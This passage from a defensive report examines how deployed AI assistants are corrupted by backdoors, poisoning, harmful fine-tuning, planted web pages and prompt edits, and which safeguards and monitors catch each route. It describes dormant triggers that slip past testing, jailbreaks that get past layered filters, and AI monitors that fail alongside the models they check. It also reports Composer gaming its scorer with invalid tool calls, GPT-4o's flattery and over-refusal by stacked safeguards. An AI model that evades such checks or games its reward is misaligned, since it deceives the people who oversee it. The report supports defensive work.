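| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice looked unaffected when it could reason before answering, but did far worse when it had to answer immediately. Allowing up to 256 tokens of reasoning, often too few for the model to finish, hid most of the change. An operator that tests a model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could see bad behavior appear without any change to the weights. An investigator might then wrongly blame the new setting alone, because turning reasoning back on would seem to fix the fault.

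Readings of Qwen's internal activity did reveal the change. When 75% of the training advice was harmful, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. But training on correct advice alone moved this reading about twice as much as adding harmful advice did. A large internal change is therefore good evidence that someone has trained the model further, but weak evidence that the training did harm.

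Kaplan recommends fine-tuning a model twice, with and without the suspect data, and comparing the two copies with reasoning on and off. This is sound advice for an operator that suspects third-party fine-tuning, but it is less useful for other routes because measured drift doesn't show where the change came from. The study used only two models, of 8 to 9 billion weights. Its questions also looked like test questions, so a model that behaved better when it detected a test could get a misleadingly good score.

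### What outsiders can't test

A user can open a clean session, switch off memory or search where the product allows it, and ask other people to try the same question. These checks are often enough to recognize a jailbreak or a bad web page. But a user usually can't replace the system prompt, inspect every passage the system retrieved, or run an earlier checkpoint of the model.

Access through an API helps a little, because the tester can supply a different system prompt. If the fault appears in the product but not through the API, the product's own software is a likely cause, as it was with Claude Code. But the company may be running different versions of the model in the product and the API. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed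 by the second test. Without version records, outsiders can see such a change but can't tell whether new training, a new setting or a different model caused it.

Investigators who can download a model's weights can run most of the tests, including the comparison with the model before fine-tuning, but they can't tell from the weights who wrote the training data. If the developer keeps that data private, an outsider may be able to show that a model has a backdoor but never learn whether a stranger planted it through the web or an employee added it during fine-tuning.

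All of these tests can miss a dormant trigger, even when the investigator has the weights and the logs. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that appears in one prompt in a million. A test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Guessing the phrase is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally in a clean session, with or without its system prompt, and in every checkpoint, so comparing versions reveals no difference.

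Investigators are much more likely to find a backdoor after it has been used, provided the operator saved the exact input. Retyping the question from a screenshot could lose the invisible character, file path or date that triggered it. Dormant poisoning is harder still to find, because the released model may have no working trigger until a customer fine-tunes it. Investigators therefore have to fine-tune a copy on harmless data and run the tests again.

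## Which safeguards fit which route?

A safeguard fits a route if it controls something the corrupting influence has to pass through. In the table, "prevents" means the safeguard makes corruption less likely, not impossible, and "limits" means it reduces the damage. The operator's changes have a separate column because they are not one of the five routes.

| Safeguard | Learning from users | Adversarial prompting | Third-party fine-tuning | Data poisoning | Retrieval contamination | Operator changes | Reason |
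|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping and screening feedback | Prevents | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | It controls only what users' reactions add to training |
| Filtering training data | Nothing | Limits | Limits | Prevents | Nothing | Nothing | It removes some planted text, and a model that never learned a dangerous subject has less for a prompt or fine-tuning to bring out |
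| Prompt filters | Limits | Prevents | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | They check users' messages, not web pages, and don't recognize unknown triggers |
| Approving sources | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Prevents | Nothing | It controls which pages reach the context |
| Deleting or blocking a page | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Limits | Nothing | It keeps the text out of future answers but doesn't change the weights |
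| Testing each new version | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | Nothing | Detects | It can reveal bad habits and weak refusals, but a hidden trigger may pass, and web pages change after the test |
| Staged release | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Fewer people get a faulty new version at first |
| Rollback of the weights | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Nothing | It undoes bad training if a clean earlier version exists |
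| Version records | Detects | Nothing | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | They show what changed before the fault, and a jailbreak changes no stored version |
| Output monitoring | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | It checks the answer whatever the cause, though someone has to set off a backdoor first |
| Limited permissions | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | A corrupted assistant still can't do what the software doesn't allow |
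| Two-person approval of prompt changes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Prevents | It applies only to the operator's own edits |

Safeguards are easily matched to the wrong route. Cleaning the training data doesn't stop a planted web page, because the assistant fetches the page after training. Deleting a page doesn't repair weights that have already learned from it. Prompt filters don't stop someone who holds the weights, because a filter is a separate program and this person can run the model without it.

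Output monitoring and limited permissions are the only safeguards that help against all five routes, so they are usually the best place to start when nobody knows how a system will be corrupted.

### Safeguards that work across routes

Limited permissions are the more dependable of the two because they don't require the model to behave well. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call such controls deterministic. Ordinary software enforces them, whereas a filter or a trained refusal only makes bad behavior less likely. Their rule is that "untrusted natural language should not directly authorize external actions". An airline's assistant might draft a refund, for example, but the payment system would check the booking and the amount before sending any money. Vassilev and colleagues similarly suggest designing applications on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output.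 Before an incident, the operator needs to list every tool and data source the assistant can use and decide which ones the assistant can do without. Limited permissions don't stop the assistant from telling a passenger something false.

Output monitoring means checking answers while the system is in use. It requires a record of normal behavior for comparison and someone with the authority to switch the system off. If 1% of answers are abusive, a person who reads 200 random answers each day has an 87% daily chance of seeing at least one. If a backdoor affects one answer in 10,000, the chance is only 2%. The operator should therefore also read answers that users complained about and answers on subjects where mistakes are dangerous. An AI monitor can check every answer, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that such monitors may fail in the same cases as the model they check.

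Monitoring also has to lead to quick action. After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, xAI announced a team to watch the chatbot around the clock, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Yet in July it took xAI 16 hours to take Grok offline.

Version records should cover the weights, the prompts and the data stores. For any answer, the operator should be able to find the model version, the prompt, the documents the software fetched and the actions the assistant took. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would also record users' approvals and the safety filters' decisions. The operator has to start keeping these records before anything goes wrong. It also needs rules on access and deletion, because the logs contain customers' private messages.

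If the baseline differs from the tested system in more than one part, people can blame the wrong part for a drop in performance. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how much memory filters reduce performance in ordinary use, and at first blamed one filter for a 4.4-point loss of accuracy. But the test of that filter had used a different model from the baseline. A new baseline showed that changing the model accounted for 2.9 points of the loss, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero.

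In a staged release, a small group of users gets the new version first. The operator must be able to run two versions at once, and it should decide in advance what would stop the release. If it doesn't, good overall scores can outweigh a specific warning, as they did with GPT-4o. At the time, the tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. After Claude Code's problems in spring 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, and to use waiting periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable.

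Rollback requires an earlier version that the operator has tested, saved and practiced restoring. Even with the older GPT-4o available, OpenAI took about a day to restore it because it wanted to keep the service stable. A company that rents a model may be unable to go back unless its contract requires the developer to keep old versions running. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend written procedures for different incidents, such as injected prompts, poisoned data and model rollback. They also note that a hostile insider could block a rollback, so no single employee should be able to delete the saved versions.

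Two-person approval guards against one careless or hostile employee, but only if nobody can bypass it. xAI already had a review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025, and someone circumvented it. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the company didn't explain how. xAI then promised stricter checks and began publishing the prompts. Yet the obsolete instructions in July came in through what xAI called an "upstream code path", according to Engadget. Approval therefore has to cover the prompt file and all code that can add text to the context.

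Reviewers also need to see enough to recognize a mistake. Several human and automated reviews missed the bug that made Claude Code lose its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 still missed it.

### How quickly companies found and fixed faults

The table measures each time from when the fault first reached users.

| Incident | What was at fault | Time to identify it | Time to fix it |
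|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | An edit to the system prompt | Hours | Hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Obsolete instructions | Not published | Offline after 16 hours |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | One line in the system prompt | 4 days | 4 days |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | A bug that deleted reasoning | More than a week | 15 days |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The weights | 3 days | 5 days |
| OpenAI's goblins, from November 2025 | A trained habit | About 4 months | Incomplete after 5 months |

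As a rough guide, companies can fix a prompt in hours, a bad checkpoint in days and a trained habit in months. Editing a prompt changes a few lines of text, while a rollback moves a whole service to different weights. To remove a habit, the developer has to find its cause, change the training and wait for the next model or the one after, as OpenAI had to with the goblins.

Finding a fault can take much longer than fixing it. Anthropic could have deleted the line limiting message length in minutes, but it took four days to learn that the line was doing harm. Its change to Claude's default amount of reasoning was only a setting, but it lasted 34 days. Repair times for retrieval faults also vary. DuckDuckGo corrected its rabies answer within days, while Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, which was a software flaw rather than a single bad page.

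A fast repair can limit a problem while a slower one is prepared, as OpenAI's prompt change did before the GPT-4o rollback. An operator should therefore be able to change its prompt quickly even when the fault is in the weights, and its approval rule needs an emergency procedure with a second person on call.

These cases come from three large companies with plenty of engineers and millions of users to report problems. A small operator would probably take longer to notice a fault.

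### Do layers of defense add up?

The usual advice is to combine defenses so that one catches what another misses. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also give this advice but warn that "Current defenses rarely compose". *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds that researchers have mostly tested defenses in isolation.

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. More generally, the share that gets past both is

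*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get through. With a correlation of 1, the figure is 10%, and the second filter adds nothing.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected open model, using jailbreaks that adapted to the defenses. One layer, a guard model trained separately to recognize harmful prompts and answers, cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3% by itself. All seven layers together cut it to 2%, a difference too small to mean much. Of the other six layers, the best let through 65% of attacks by itself, and all six together let through 57%. None of the four pairs of layers tested did better than the stronger layer in the pair alone.

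Correlated misses are only part of the explanation. Four of the seven layers blocked almost none of 800 shared attack prompts, so they could add little to any combination. The guard model's effectiveness also depended on the attack, since a different method got past it 19% of the time.

The layers' unnecessary refusals added up. The full set refused 83% of harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the unprotected model. It refused 23 of the 100 prompts even though no layer refused them when tested alone.

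By contrast, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that combining four controls in a system of several AI agents cut the rate of successful prompt injections from 31.2% to 4.2%, while a typical task took 4.7% longer. One control verified which agent had sent a message, and the others cleaned text from tools, restricted permissions, and looked for unusual behavior.

These findings are compatible. Filters that all judge the same text may duplicate one another, or one may catch nearly all the attacks that they catch together. A permission limit can still stop an attack that every filter misses. An operator with one good filter should therefore usually spend next on permissions or sources, not on another filter. It should also test the complete system. Based on their tests of single layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed would have expected 47% of attacks to get through all six layers, ten percentage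 points below the actual figure.

### Three deployments on a limited budget

Suppose a coding company, an airline and a search company can each afford only a few safeguards in the first year.

The coding company's assistant learns from users' reactions and can edit files and run commands. The company should start by limiting the assistant's permissions, because a bad command could destroy a customer's work whichever route corrupted the assistant. The company can run the assistant in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, and ask the programmer to approve risky commands.

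The next safeguard is to save checkpoints, each with the feedback that went into it. The company has to keep enough of them to cover the time a fault may go unnoticed. OpenAI took three days to recognize a fault. In that time, a model updated every five hours, like Jackson and colleagues' Composer, could go through 14 more versions. Cursor has reported a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, its code-completion model, which would allow 36 to 48. A company that kept only the last ten versions might have no clean one to restore.

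Cursor's third priority should be to monitor behavior the reward doesn't measure, such as how often the assistant asks questions or switches off a security check. Caps on each user's influence can wait a little, because the faults Cursor has described came from its reward, not from attackers. Caps would matter more if Cursor tailored Composer to particular organizations, as it is considering, because each person would then supply a larger share of the feedback.

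The airline's chatbot runs on an open-weight model that the airline fine-tuned. The airline should first compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, using ordinary questions as well as forbidden requests. This test is cheap, and any refusals lost in fine-tuning would affect every passenger. The airline should then make sure the chatbot can't approve refunds or agree to prices, which costs little if the booking system already checks both.

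The airline also needs its own guard model, since a downloaded model doesn't come with a developer's monitoring service. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results favor one strong guard model over several weak filters. However, their guard model caused 26% of the harmless prompts to be refused, so the airline should test any guard model on real passengers' questions first. The airline can introduce two-person approval of prompt changes immediately, since it takes only a few minutes of a colleague's time. It should also have staff ready to take over the chat in case the original model is itself poisoned.

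The search company should begin by logging every passage its assistant receives and building a way to block a page, including stored copies, within minutes. Nobody can predict where the next planted page will appear, so fast removal is more useful than a long list of bad sites. The company should then choose approved sources for risky facts, such as phone numbers and drug doses. If the assistant can also send email or read private files, the company should restrict those permissions before doing anything else, because a planted instruction could otherwise cause the assistant to leak data before anyone has checked the log. Rolling back weights and cleaning training data are poor uses of this company's money, since neither removes a planted page.

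If the search assistant has memory, asking users before it saves a note from a web page is better than filtering notes each time it retrieves them. In Bhowmik's study, one such filter dropped only 2.2% of the notes it judged in harmless conversations, but it withheld at least one note from 14.9% of questions. A blind audit found a good reason for only 2 of 50 removals. Accuracy didn't measurably fall, so most of the lost notes may not have mattered, but the study was too small to rule out a 2.6-point drop.

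### Who can act, and who pays

Only the developer can filter pretraining data or train the original model to refuse harmful requests, and it passes at least some of the cost on to its customers. Whoever retrains a model on feedback, which for a downloaded model is the operator, has to screen that feedback, save checkpoints and test each version. The operator also pays for any prompt filters it adds, approved sources, permissions, logs, monitoring and prompt approvals. Users can do little except delete bad notes and report bad answers, though safeguards can slow down the answers they get and make the model refuse harmless requests.

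The computing for safeguards often costs less than people might expect. Running all four memory defenses that Bhowmik tested increased token use by 4.5%. Staff time is probably the larger expense, because someone has to read flagged answers, review changes and practice rollbacks.

Incentives to prevent damage are weakest when the party that could prevent it doesn't suffer from it. A forum loses little if an assistant repeats a false comment from its pages. A developer may lose less from a poisoned model than the hospital that uses it. An operator can reduce this problem by contract, for example by requiring the developer to announce new versions and disclose any poisoned data it finds.

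### Would companies have to report these failures?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but their definitions would exclude most of the failures that corrupt deployed assistants. They wouldn't have covered Tay's abusive tweets, GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's praise for Hitler or DuckDuckGo's false report.

SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

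- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or loss of control. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. If a developer caught an intruder's changes to the weights before anyone was hurt, it probably wouldn't have to report them under those categories.

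Suppose a planted page leads the pharmacy's assistant to tell a customer to stop taking blood pressure tablets, and the customer dies. Neither law would normally require a report, because the pharmacy isn't a frontier developer and nobody has altered the weights. An employee's unauthorized prompt edit wouldn't count as tampering with the weights either. Poisoned votes are harder to classify, because they change the weights through training that the developer authorized. The clearest reportable case would be an intruder who altered a frontier model's weights and caused an injury.

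New York's law is faster than California's but not much broader. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shares some key definitions with California's, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that the law's deception category also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. Composer's deliberately invalid tool calls, which got around Cursor's scoring, wouldn't come close to meeting that requirement.

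New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, even if they only reasonably believe one has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives California's limit as 15 days from discovery. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. California's law, as posted on the legal site CounselStack, also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so another company with the same weakness might never see them.
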